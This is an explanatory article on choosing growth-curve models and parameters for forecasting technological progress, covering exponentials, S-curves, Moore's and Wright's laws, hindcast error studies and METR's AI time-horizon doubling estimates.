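# Exponential and S-curve models of technological progress and how to choose their parameters

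## Growth curves and what they measure

A growth curve is an equation that relates a measure of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the price of a solar panel, to time. Forecasters fit the curve to past data and extend it into the future. Most choose from three families of curves. An exponential multiplies the quantity by the same factor in each period. An S-curve rises slowly, then fast, and then levels off at a ceiling. A hyperbola accelerates until it exceeds any exponential. Forecasters also chain S-curves together, with a new technology taking over as an old one levels off, and the chain can look like an exponential for a long time.

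Each equation has a few parameters, which are numbers the forecaster has to supply, such as a rate, a ceiling, or a date. Two forecasters who accept the same history can make forecasts that differ by decades because they chose different parameters or different equations, and sometimes only because they plotted different quantities.

### Growth rate and doubling time

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per unit of time. If A is the quantity and dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time at a given moment, the growth rate is dA/dt divided by A. A country that adds 5 gigawatts of wind power in a year to an existing 100 has the same growth rate as one that adds 50 to an existing 1,000, although the second builds ten times as much.

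A quantity that grows continuously at a constant rate g has a doubling time of ln 2 / g, where ln 2 (the natural logarithm of 2) is about 0.693. At 10% a year, it doubles in 6.9 years. If the quantity instead ends each year 10% larger than it began, it doubles in 7.3 years. The difference between the two ways of stating growth is small at slow rates but large at the rates common in AI. Something that doubles every four months has a continuous growth rate of 208% a year, but after twelve months it is eight times as large, a gain of 700%. Because both percentages describe the same growth, stating the doubling time is clearer.

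A quantity that starts at 3 and doubles every year goes 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 96. Its yearly gains also double, so on an ordinary chart the curve bends sharply upward. The base-10 logarithms of the same numbers are 0.48, 0.78, 1.08, 1.38, 1.68 and 1.98, each 0.30 more than the last. A logarithmic axis shows equal ratios as equal distances, so the step from 3 to 6 takes up as much height as the step from 48 to 96, and the points fall on a straight line. A steeper line means a higher growth rate. If the line bends downward, the growth rate is falling, though the absolute yearly gains may still be increasing.

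### Three equations

The three families differ in what happens to the growth rate as the quantity gets larger.

- Exponential: (1/A) dA/dt = k
- Logistic: (1/A) dA/dt = k(1 − A/L)
- Hyperbola: (1/A) dA/dt = kA^(r−1), with r greater than 1

In the exponential the growth rate is a constant, k, and the solution is A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value.

The standard S-curve is the logistic, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised in the 1830s to describe populations. Its equation is dA/dt = rA(1 − A/L), where A is the quantity being measured, L is its ceiling, and r is the proportional growth rate when A is far below L. Growth is nearly exponential while A is a small fraction of L. The proportional growth rate is a tenth below r when A reaches a tenth of the ceiling, half of r at half the ceiling, and close to zero near the ceiling. The absolute gain per year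 peaks at half the ceiling, which is the curve's inflection point.

In the hyperbola the growth rate rises with the level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of AI systems that help to build better AI systems, starts from the same rule in the form dA/dt = kA^r. Growth is linear at r = 0, quadratic at r = ½ and exponential at r = 1. Any r above 1 gives superexponential growth, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, and under this particular rule A becomes infinite at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity. According to the essay, probably no one in the field expects a real quantity to do this. Something that the equation leaves out has to take over before that date.

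The table shows how slowly exponential, logistic and hyperbolic curves diverge when each takes twelve months to double for the first time. It lists the months that each later doubling takes for a logistic that starts at 1% of its ceiling and for a mild hyperbola with r = 1.1.

| Doubling | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 12.0 | 12.2 | 11.2 |
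| 3rd | 12.0 | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| 4th | 12.0 | 13.4 | 9.7 |
| 5th | 12.0 | 15.4 | 9.1 |
| 6th | 12.0 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| 7th | 12.0 | never | 7.9 |

The three curves look much alike for the first three doublings, which take about three years. The exponential has grown eightfold after 36 months, the logistic after just under 37 and the hyperbola after just under 34, and ordinary scatter in the data would easily hide these differences. Later, the curves diverge sharply. After six doublings the logistic is at 64% of its ceiling, so it cannot double again. The hyperbola's doubling times shrink by about 7% at each step, and the infinite series of them adds up to 179 months, so it reaches infinity a little under fifteen years after the start.

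### The same progress on different scales

A technology can be measured by more than one quantity, so calling A "the quantity", as we have so far, causes problems. Chess is a clear example. Players and programs have Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. The gap between two ratings determines the odds of winning. Ignoring draws, a player who is D points ahead has odds of 10^(D/400) to 1. Imagine a program that always plays the same opponent, whose strength never changes. The program starts 600 points behind and gains 100 points every year.

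| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −600 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 2 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 4 | −200 | 0.3 | 24% |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | +200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 10 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 12 | +600 | 32 | 97% |

The same program's progress follows a different curve depending on how it is measured. It is a straight line in Elo points and an exponential in the odds of winning, which double every fourteen months or a little more. It is a logistic in the chance of winning, with its inflection point in year 6 and its ceiling at 100%.

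Real chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* criticizes papers that contrast this "linear" progress with faster progress elsewhere, because the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed player. Some quantities have a scale that people care about for independent reasons, such as dollars or kilowatt-hours. The general capability of an AI system has no agreed scale, and the essay leaves open whether any scale is objectively more natural than another. A claim that AI is improving exponentially therefore needs to specify the unit.

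Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line, but it can't remove a finite-time singularity. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

The last column of the chess table levels off because a percentage cannot exceed 100. The program is still gaining 100 points a year.

Most AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, report a bounded score of this kind. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how AI systems learn to ace a benchmark almost as soon as it appears, and how no long trend line forms because scores on the harder benchmark that follows can't be compared with the old ones. A flattening benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that progress in the technology is slowing.

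Some measures of progress have no built-in limit. A price per unit can keep halving without reaching zero, so its line on a logarithmic chart can fall indefinitely, though whether a real technology can sustain this depends on physics and money. Sometimes the same data can give either a measure with a limit or one without. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, volunteers have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Fewer than two minutes remain to be saved, but the speed-up, 33-fold so far, has no arithmetical limit.

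Reliability works the same way. If a machine fails once in 10 attempts, then once in 100, then once in 1,000, the average time between failures grows tenfold at each step, while the success rate rises only from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that if the time between failures went to infinity, the success rate would only reach 100%, which is not impossible.

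The unbounded measure that matters most for AI forecasting is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly by timing people, then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to its chance of success as human time increases. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

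A two-hour horizon means that a system can replace two hours of human labour half the time. The name misleads people into thinking that the system works alone for two hours, which METR (2026) had to correct; the system is usually much faster than a person. The horizon also doesn't cover everything a person could do in two hours, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained, and have answers that a program can check. Even within the suite, "half the time" is an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

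The logistic in this procedure runs over task length, not calendar time, so it implies nothing about whether AI progress will level off. It does tie the two kinds of measure together. If h is the horizon and t the length of a task, the fitted curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

where a sets how sharply success falls off with length. This is the Elo formula in other clothes, with the task in the role of the opponent. Set a to 1 for simplicity and consider an eight-hour task. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds 11% of the time, one with an eight-hour horizon 50%, and one with a 64-hour horizon 89%. A horizon that doubles on schedule, for as long as anyone likes, thus produces an S-curve in the score on any fixed test.

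The units of the time horizon need the same care as Elo points. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The last figure was twice that of GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier. Measured in hours, those two months brought as much progress as the entire previous history of AI, but they brought only one of the roughly ten and a half doublings since GPT-3.5. Few people would accept the increase in hours as a measure of how much better the model was. The 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

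### Performance, cost and adoption

Charts of technological progress often mix a technology's performance, cost and number of users. For passenger aircraft, the measures might be cruising speed, cost per seat-kilometre and passengers carried per year. A trend in one is weak evidence of a trend in the others.

Even performance alone can follow several curves. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI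 and Google that benchmark horizons badly overstate the length of real research task that AI can handle. He reports that the 80% reliability horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. METR's measurements of its own tasks can still be correct, because the mix of tasks differs and messy work inside a company may be on another curve, with its own level and growth rate.

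An AI system can be capable of making an improvement but cost more than a human researcher would. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the two produce the same improvement. The AI is more cost-effective below that budget, and the human is above it. For the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated that human researchers cost about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed, based on roughly 16 hours of work at $150 an hour, but stressed the estimate's uncertainty. The Decoder reports that six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

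A chart of spending can also miss growth in use when prices fall. If unit sales double every year while the price per unit halves, total spending stays flat even though the technology is spreading exponentially.

Adoption depends on trust and habit as well as price. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reached the upper edge of METR's range with a time horizon of roughly 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that this record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand work over. Adoption is also usually measured as a share of firms or households, so it has to level off by 100% even if the technology is still getting better and cheaper as fast as ever.

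## Exponential growth as the default forecast

Forecasters who know little about a technology beyond its record of steady progress usually assume that its past growth rate will continue.

- Many technologies have improved at a roughly constant proportional rate.
- Whatever produced that rate usually goes on operating.
- An exponential has two parameters, a level and a rate. A curve with four, such as an exponential whose rate changes once at an unknown date, has more freedom to fit noise.
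- A forecaster without better knowledge should therefore extend the rate.

Researchers have tested these claims mostly on the cost of manufactured goods and energy, because long records exist for those.

### How steady the rates have been

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) contrast three energy technologies. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. The cost of nuclear electricity has roughly doubled or tripled since the first commercial plants. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. Since 1980 the price of solar panels has fallen by about 10% a year.

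Of the 66 cost series in the collection, 53 showed a statistically significant improvement, so most of the technologies look more like solar panels than like coal. But the rates vary enormously. Transistors became about 39% cheaper each year, and Japanese beer about 3%. Even if a technology has a steady rate of improvement, that rate can't be used to forecast a different technology.

Some of these series are also not very steady. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fitted exponentials to 62 technologies and found that the fits ranged from very good to rather poor. Many of the series are short and noisy, and a straight line on a logarithmic chart is often just the simplest fit to such data.

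### Why a rate might persist

One reason a technology might improve at a constant percentage rate is that each improvement acts on what already exists. An engineer who finds a way to use 3% less silicon saves 3% of whatever the silicon costs, so the same improvement saves less money as silicon gets cheaper. If such improvements arrive at a steady pace, the cost falls by the same percentage each year, which is an exponential decline.

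This doesn't explain why the tenth 3% should be as easy to find as the first. It is often harder to find, and then the rate holds only if research effort grows. Suppose each halving of cost takes twice as much research as the one before, and research spending doubles every three years. The cost then halves every three years, just as it would if research had never become harder. If spending stops growing, the next halving takes more than four years and the one after that nearly nine.

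The cost of making computer chips has grown exponentially. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) cites an estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years. No company's income can keep pace with that tenfold rise per decade for many decades. Research effort can also grow faster than before, for example if AI systems did more of their own research, and the rate of progress would then rise.

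Sales often pay for the growing effort. A cheaper product sells more, and the prospect of larger sales encourages firms to spend on the next improvement. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) mentions this as one explanation of why costs fall as production accumulates.

Whether rates persist can be tested without knowing which of these mechanisms matters most. Farmer and Lafond estimated each technology's rate from its last 4, 8, 12 or 16 yearly changes and then forecast the following years. Longer windows gave smaller errors, by about as much as expected if each technology's rate were constant. Some series had clear breaks in trend, but these were too small and too rare to spoil the forecasts overall. More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few series were long enough to check.

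### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any cost that falls exponentially with time:

y = Be^(−mt)

Here y is the cost of one unit, t is time, m is the yearly rate of decline and B is a constant.

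Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing in the 1930s, related cost to experience instead:

y = Bx^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). According to Our World in Data's *Learning curve*, the price of solar panels fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity for more than four decades, which gives w = 0.32.

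The two laws have very different implications for policy. A subsidy that raises output would make costs fall sooner under Wright's law, if production really is the cause, but would have no effect under Moore's law, in which costs depend only on time.

Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production is x = Ae^(gt), then t = ln(x/A)/g. Substituting this into Moore's law, where cost is proportional to e^(−mt), gives a cost proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

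Lafond and colleagues estimated m, g and w separately for 51 technologies. The table lists five of these technologies, with m and g converted to halving and doubling times.

| Technology | Years of data | Cost halves in | Cumulative production doubles in | m/g | Measured w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 1.4 years | 1.2 years | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | 1.6 years | 1.1 years | 0.70 | 0.68 |
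| Solar panels | 41 | 5.7 years | 2.2 years | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Beer | 17 | 19 years | 4.7 years | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Wind turbines | 19 | 18 years | 1.9 years | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The match is close except for wind turbines, whose production grew in bursts. For most products, even erratic output makes little difference because cumulative production smooths out the yearly swings. An industry that has long grown at 10% a year has already made about ten years' worth of its current output, so a year in which output halves adds 5% to the total instead of 10%. In the data for primary aluminium, yearly growth in output typically differed from its average by 26 percentage points, while yearly growth in cumulative output differed by only 4.

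The two laws give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If manufacturers doubled the growth rate of cumulative solar production, the price would halve every 2.9 years under Wright's law, but still every 5.7 years under Moore's law. If annual output stopped growing, each doubling of cumulative production would take about twice as long as the last, so under Wright's law progress would keep slowing down without reaching a ceiling.

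Few historical cases allow a clean test of this kind, and the evidence about causes is mixed. Lafond and colleagues note that low prices attract buyers, so lower costs can increase production as well as result from it. They also cite a study of technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though accumulated experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. That is evidence for Moore's law.

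### The 2013 hindcasts

The 62 series that Nagy and colleagues used in 2013 cover chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other products, over periods of 10 to 39 years. The measure of progress was the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. They compared six proposed laws, which differ in the quantity that the cost depends on:

- Moore: time
- Wright: cumulative production
- lagged Wright: cumulative production up to the previous year
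- Goddard: annual production, on the theory that economies of scale drive the cost down
- Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen: annual production and earlier cumulative production together
- Nordhaus: time and cumulative production together

The study tested each law by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from data up to a past date and comparing it with what followed. For each technology, it fitted each law to the data up to a past year and forecast the later years. Repeating this from other starting years gave 37,745 forecast errors.

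Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law. Nordhaus's law performed so badly that it was left out of the final ranking. Among the other five, Goddard's law was less accurate at short horizons, and the law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen was less accurate at long ones, as was Moore's law to a lesser extent. The differences among these five were small, and the typical error for any of them is a factor of roughly 1.5 after ten years and roughly 3 after twenty.

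Forecast accuracy differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast, and none of them improves quickly.

The hindcasts that Wright's law narrowly won also used actual later production, which a real forecaster would not know. The law gives the cost at a stated level of cumulative production, so someone forecasting costs in 2040 has to forecast production first, which adds error. Lafond and colleagues, who explicitly assumed that future production was known, still found Wright's law only slightly ahead, although they cite one earlier study, by Alberth in 2008, that found it vastly superior. They conclude that Moore's law is more convenient and just as good when the forecaster expects business as usual.

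Other comparisons of forecasting models have also found none that is consistently best. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, reports one in which every model gave acceptable forecasts but none was best on all the data sets.

### The price of extra parameters

Nordhaus's law contains Moore's and Wright's laws as special cases, so it must fit past data at least as well as either of them, but its forecasts in the 2013 results were erratic.

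Suppose a product's cost falls by 10% a year while its cumulative production grows by 30%, both as continuous rates. Nordhaus's law splits the change in cost between a yearly drift, a, and an effect of production, c. Any pair of values with a + 0.3c = −0.1 fits the data equally well, but these pairs give different cost forecasts if the growth of production slows to 20%.

| Drift (a) | Effect of production (c) | Past change in cost | Forecast change in cost |
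|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | −10% a year | −10% a year |
| 0 | −0.33 | −10% a year | −7% a year |
| 0.5 | −2 | −10% a year | +10% a year |

All three rows fit the past equally well. The first row is Moore's law, the second is Wright's, and the third is nonsense that a little noise in the data could easily produce. The two simpler laws exclude it by fixing a or c at zero in advance.

The law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen also has an extra parameter, which Nagy and colleagues blame for its poor long-range forecasts. Lafond and colleagues say that fitting more than one parameter to series this short often makes forecasts worse.

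The hindcasts are decent support for preferring simple laws, since they show that simple laws forecast costs better than some complicated ones. But none of the six laws is an S-curve in time, so the hindcasts provide no direct evidence that an exponential forecasts better than a logistic. If a technology is close to a physical limit, an equation that omits the limit has one fewer parameter but will forecast badly.

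### A century of information technology

In 2011, two years before the hindcasts, three of the same four researchers published evidence against the plain exponential. Nagy and colleagues examined six trends in information technology: storage per unit of volume, bandwidth, calculations per second, and the cost-adjusted version of each. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The storage data begin with punched cards and the computing data with mechanical calculators. The researchers kept only record-setting points, so each series traces the best performance available at the time.

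They then fitted the rule dA/dt = kA^r, introduced above with the hyperbola, without fixing r in advance. In all six cases, the fitted r was above 1, the value for an exponential, by a statistically significant margin, so doubling times had been shrinking.

The researchers estimated the date of each trend's finite-time singularity, but the uncertainties were much too large for the dates to be meaningful. They also doubted the hyperbola itself, because two other curves fit the data about equally well. One was a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially but the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. The other was a broken exponential, made of two exponentials joined at a break. On a score that penalizes extra parameters, the broken exponential beat the hyperbola in five of six cases, but by margins too small to be conclusive. The researchers still expected the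 broken exponential to forecast poorly, because a model that allows one unexplained break gives no reason to rule out another.

These results concern fits to past data, and the study describes such fits as an unreliable guide to the future. It rejects the plain exponential as a description of the whole period but does not establish what a forecaster should have used instead.

The same kind of technology follows an exponential in one study and departs from it in the other mostly because the studies cover different lengths of time. If a technology's doubling time shrinks linearly from 4 years in 1900 to 1 year in 2000, it is 2.8 years in 1940. A forecast that extends the 1940 rate to 1960 underestimates performance by a factor of about 1.9, which is within the ordinary error of the 2013 hindcasts. Extending the same rate to 2000 underestimates performance by a factor of more than 7,000.

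Most series in the 2013 study cover no more than a few decades. Farmer and Lafond take the long records as a sign that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less. The long records also cover several technologies, such as vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, so what looks like a single smooth curve may be a chain of S-curves.

Extending a constant rate can therefore underestimate or overestimate progress. It would have underestimated progress in computing over a century, and it slightly overestimated progress for the mixed collection of goods at horizons beyond 11 years.

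### The missing failures

Price records spanning decades exist only for technologies that succeeded. The 2013 dataset required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures, which excludes inventions that never found buyers. Lafond and colleagues say that their database comes from learning curves already in the literature and is not a representative sample.

Farmer and Lafond also removed the 13 of 66 series that showed no significant improvement, among them crude oil, motor gasoline, maize, refined cane sugar and nuclear electricity. This suited their purpose of studying technologies that improve, but they applied the test to each whole series. A hindcast from the sixth year of a record therefore covered only technologies that improved over the whole record, and a forecaster in that year could not have known which ones those would be.

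Records can also end just before an event that might have changed the trend. Chemicals make up a large part of these datasets, and many of the chemical series end around 1972 because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published that year. The oil crisis of 1973 then raised the price of the raw material for many of these chemicals, but the hindcasts don't cover what happened to their trends afterwards.

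The choice of measure can introduce the same bias. *Metric selection bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to citing the slowdown in Moore's law as proof of general stagnation. It argues that people choose to analyze Moore's law because its past was extraordinary, so it is far from a random draw from possible measures of progress. An optimist who uses transistors to show how fast technology moves makes the same mistake in the other direction.

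The datasets contain few technologies that improved steadily for two or three years and then stalled. This gap could seriously distort a forecast for a technology with only two or three years of data. It does little harm when the technology has improved steadily for fifteen years, because the relevant comparisons are other technologies that lasted that long.

### A starting estimate

The evidence is good enough to justify a starting estimate. A forecaster can extend a technology's own measured rate over a period that is short relative to the historical record, and put wide error bars around the result. This simple method can be useful because the alternatives are often poor. Farmer and Lafond report that expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They still recommend using expert opinion alongside the trend,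 because experts may know things that past prices don't show.

Forecasters should adjust the estimated growth rate as they learn more. Learning that research budgets have stopped growing is a reason to lower it, and learning that production is about to double is a reason to raise it if Wright's law is closer to the truth.

The evidence does not support treating exponential growth as a law for whole categories of technology. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), from the AI safety institute MIRI, quotes a book that describes nearly all of medicine as "now an information technology and therefore on an exponential trajectory." MIRI agrees that exponential trends are surprisingly common. But the book assumes that a field starts to grow exponentially because it becomes digital, and the growth rates in these studies come from measuring one product at a time.

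## Estimating an exponential's rate, its error and its duration

Before extending a technology's growth rate, a forecaster has to measure it, usually by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of past data and taking its slope.

Suppose five yearly readings of some measure of performance are 10, 14, 20, 28 and 60. Their natural logarithms are 2.30, 2.64, 3.00, 3.33 and 4.09. Least-squares regression fits the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to these points. Its slope is 0.43 a year, so the doubling time is 0.693/0.43, or 1.6 years. Extending the line by one year gives a predicted reading of 78.

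The forecast of 78 looks too low because it is only 30% above the latest reading of 60, while a quantity growing at 0.43 a year should gain 53% in a year. The fitted line passes through 51 in the final year, so forecasting 78 means assuming that the excess over the line will vanish. That is reasonable if a measurement error pushed the last reading up. If the jump came from a better design, the gain should last, and the forecast should start from 60.

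### What a high R² hides

The R² of a regression is the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. When a series rises strongly, most of its variation is the rise itself, and almost any rising line will account for most of that. A high R², such as the 0.96 for the five readings above, is therefore weak evidence that a trend is reliable, though forecasters often cite such values as a sign that it is.

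If a quantity grows without noise at a continuous rate of 20% a year for ten years and then 40% a year for ten more, a straight line fitted to its logarithms has an R² of 0.97. The line's slope is 30% a year, which was never the true rate, and its forecast for ten years after the data end is too low by a factor of more than four. Even the running total of a series of coin flips, which has no trend, often drifts far enough in one direction to give a fairly high R².

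A regression's error bars can mislead in the same way. The standard formula treats each point's deviation from the line as independent. If a good year leaves the technology permanently ahead, neighbouring points tend to deviate in the same direction, so twenty of them carry much less information than the formula assumes.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond drop the assumption that costs return to a line. They use a random walk with drift:

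y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Each shock permanently shifts the level. The forecast is the latest value plus the drift multiplied by the number of years ahead.

The drift estimate is the average of the last m yearly changes in the logarithm. The intermediate values cancel, so this equals the last logarithm minus the first, divided by m. For the five readings above, the drift is 0.45 and the forecast for the next year is 94, compared with 78 from the regression. On the historical cost data, the random walk's forecasts were more accurate on average than the regression's, especially over short horizons.

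A forecast for τ years ahead can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive every year, and because their variances add up, they contribute τσ². The drift is also only an estimate. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of σ²/m, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which contributes τ²σ²/m. The variance of the forecast error is therefore

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With σ = 0.2 and ten years of past changes, a ten-year forecast has a variance of 0.04 × (10 + 10), or 0.8. The standard deviation is 0.89 in logarithms, or a factor of about 2.4 (e^0.89) either way. If the central forecast is $100, roughly two-thirds of outcomes should fall between $41 and $245. Future shocks and the uncertain drift contribute equally to the variance here because the forecast horizon is as long as the window of past data. At longer horizons, the uncertain drift contributes more.

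Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts for 53 technologies. From every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and the noise from just five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated noise so that they could pool errors from different technologies, such as transistors and beer. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

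### Shocks that persist

They attribute the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. In the corrected model, each year's change contains a new shock plus a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. Shocks in the same direction then pile up instead of cancelling, and the variance becomes

σ²[(1 + θ² + 2θ(m−1)/m)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

where σ is still the standard deviation of the yearly changes. Setting θ to zero gives back the simpler formula.

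Most of the series are too short to estimate θ separately, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all of them. Averaging the estimates from individual series gave 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. They chose 0.63 because it matched the errors well. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a true prediction would be, but this single value did fit all the horizons from 1 to 20 years reasonably well.

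The table shows one standard deviation of forecast error as a factor either way, again with σ = 0.2.

| Years ahead | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 30 | m = 10, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 8.0 |

These factors apply only when the forecaster knows σ. In the simpler model, estimating σ from the same m changes multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated σ², by (m−1)/(m−3), which is a 29% increase for ten changes and a doubling for five.

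Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices to estimate a drift of −0.10 and σ = 0.15. Their central forecast extended this decline from 2013, which implies a price of about $0.15 a watt in 2030. They gave about a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

Fast-improving technologies also tend to be noisy. Across the 53 technologies, σ was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Milk had a rate of 0.02 and a σ of 0.02, while DNA sequencing had a rate of 0.84 and a σ of 0.83. The table's σ of 0.2 is typical of a technology that improves at about 24% a year. The table is probably too optimistic for technologies that improve much faster.

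Switching to Wright's law doesn't avoid these errors. Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws' errors forecast by forecast and found that they had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. When solar prices fall faster than Moore's law predicts, they usually fall faster than Wright's law predicts too.

### METR's regression

For AI time horizons, the best-known estimate of the rate comes from an ordinary regression. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 were software tasks that take 1 minute to 30 hours, and 7 were eight-hour machine-learning research problems. The human completion times came mostly from more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

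The researchers then regressed the logarithm of each model's 50% time horizon on its release date. The horizons ran from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for its o3, released in April 2025. The doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Measurement errors affect this slope less than they affect any one model's horizon. If the tasks are easy for AI systems, every model's horizon is too long, and the line shifts upward without getting steeper. If every horizon were ten times too long, AI systems would reach a given horizon about two years later than forecast, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings.

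Kwa and colleagues computed the interval by resampling tasks and attempts, so it covers only the variation from testing the same models on a different draw of similar tasks. It leaves out future shocks (the τσ² of the random walk) and the possibility that the rate itself changes. They already suspected a change, because o3 lay significantly above the long-run line and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

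### Three doubling times from one chart

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) updated the estimates using 228 tasks, and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time now depended heavily on the starting year. The last column of the table projects the horizon one year ahead at each new rate, starting from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

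| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours |

The three forecasts come from the same chart but differ by a factor of almost five after one year. Both faster rates on the new tasks lie outside the 2025 confidence interval.

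The choice of tasks also changes the estimated rate. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones made the line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped by a fifth, although most of the models were the same. For the 2019 row, METR had to reuse its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

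A short window is also more sensitive to errors in the newest measurements, which are the least certain. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had lengthened its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. It also found that leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, or by 0.7 doublings. An error of that size in the last point changes a rate measured between a window's first and last points by about 0.4 doublings a year over two years, but by only 0.1 over seven. The rates since 2019 and since 2024 differ by more than two doublings a year, so one such error can't explain the gap.

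The longest window worked best in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts because the rates there were close to constant. When the rate has changed, old data bias the estimate. A shorter window reduces that bias but makes the estimate noisier, so the forecaster has to balance the two.

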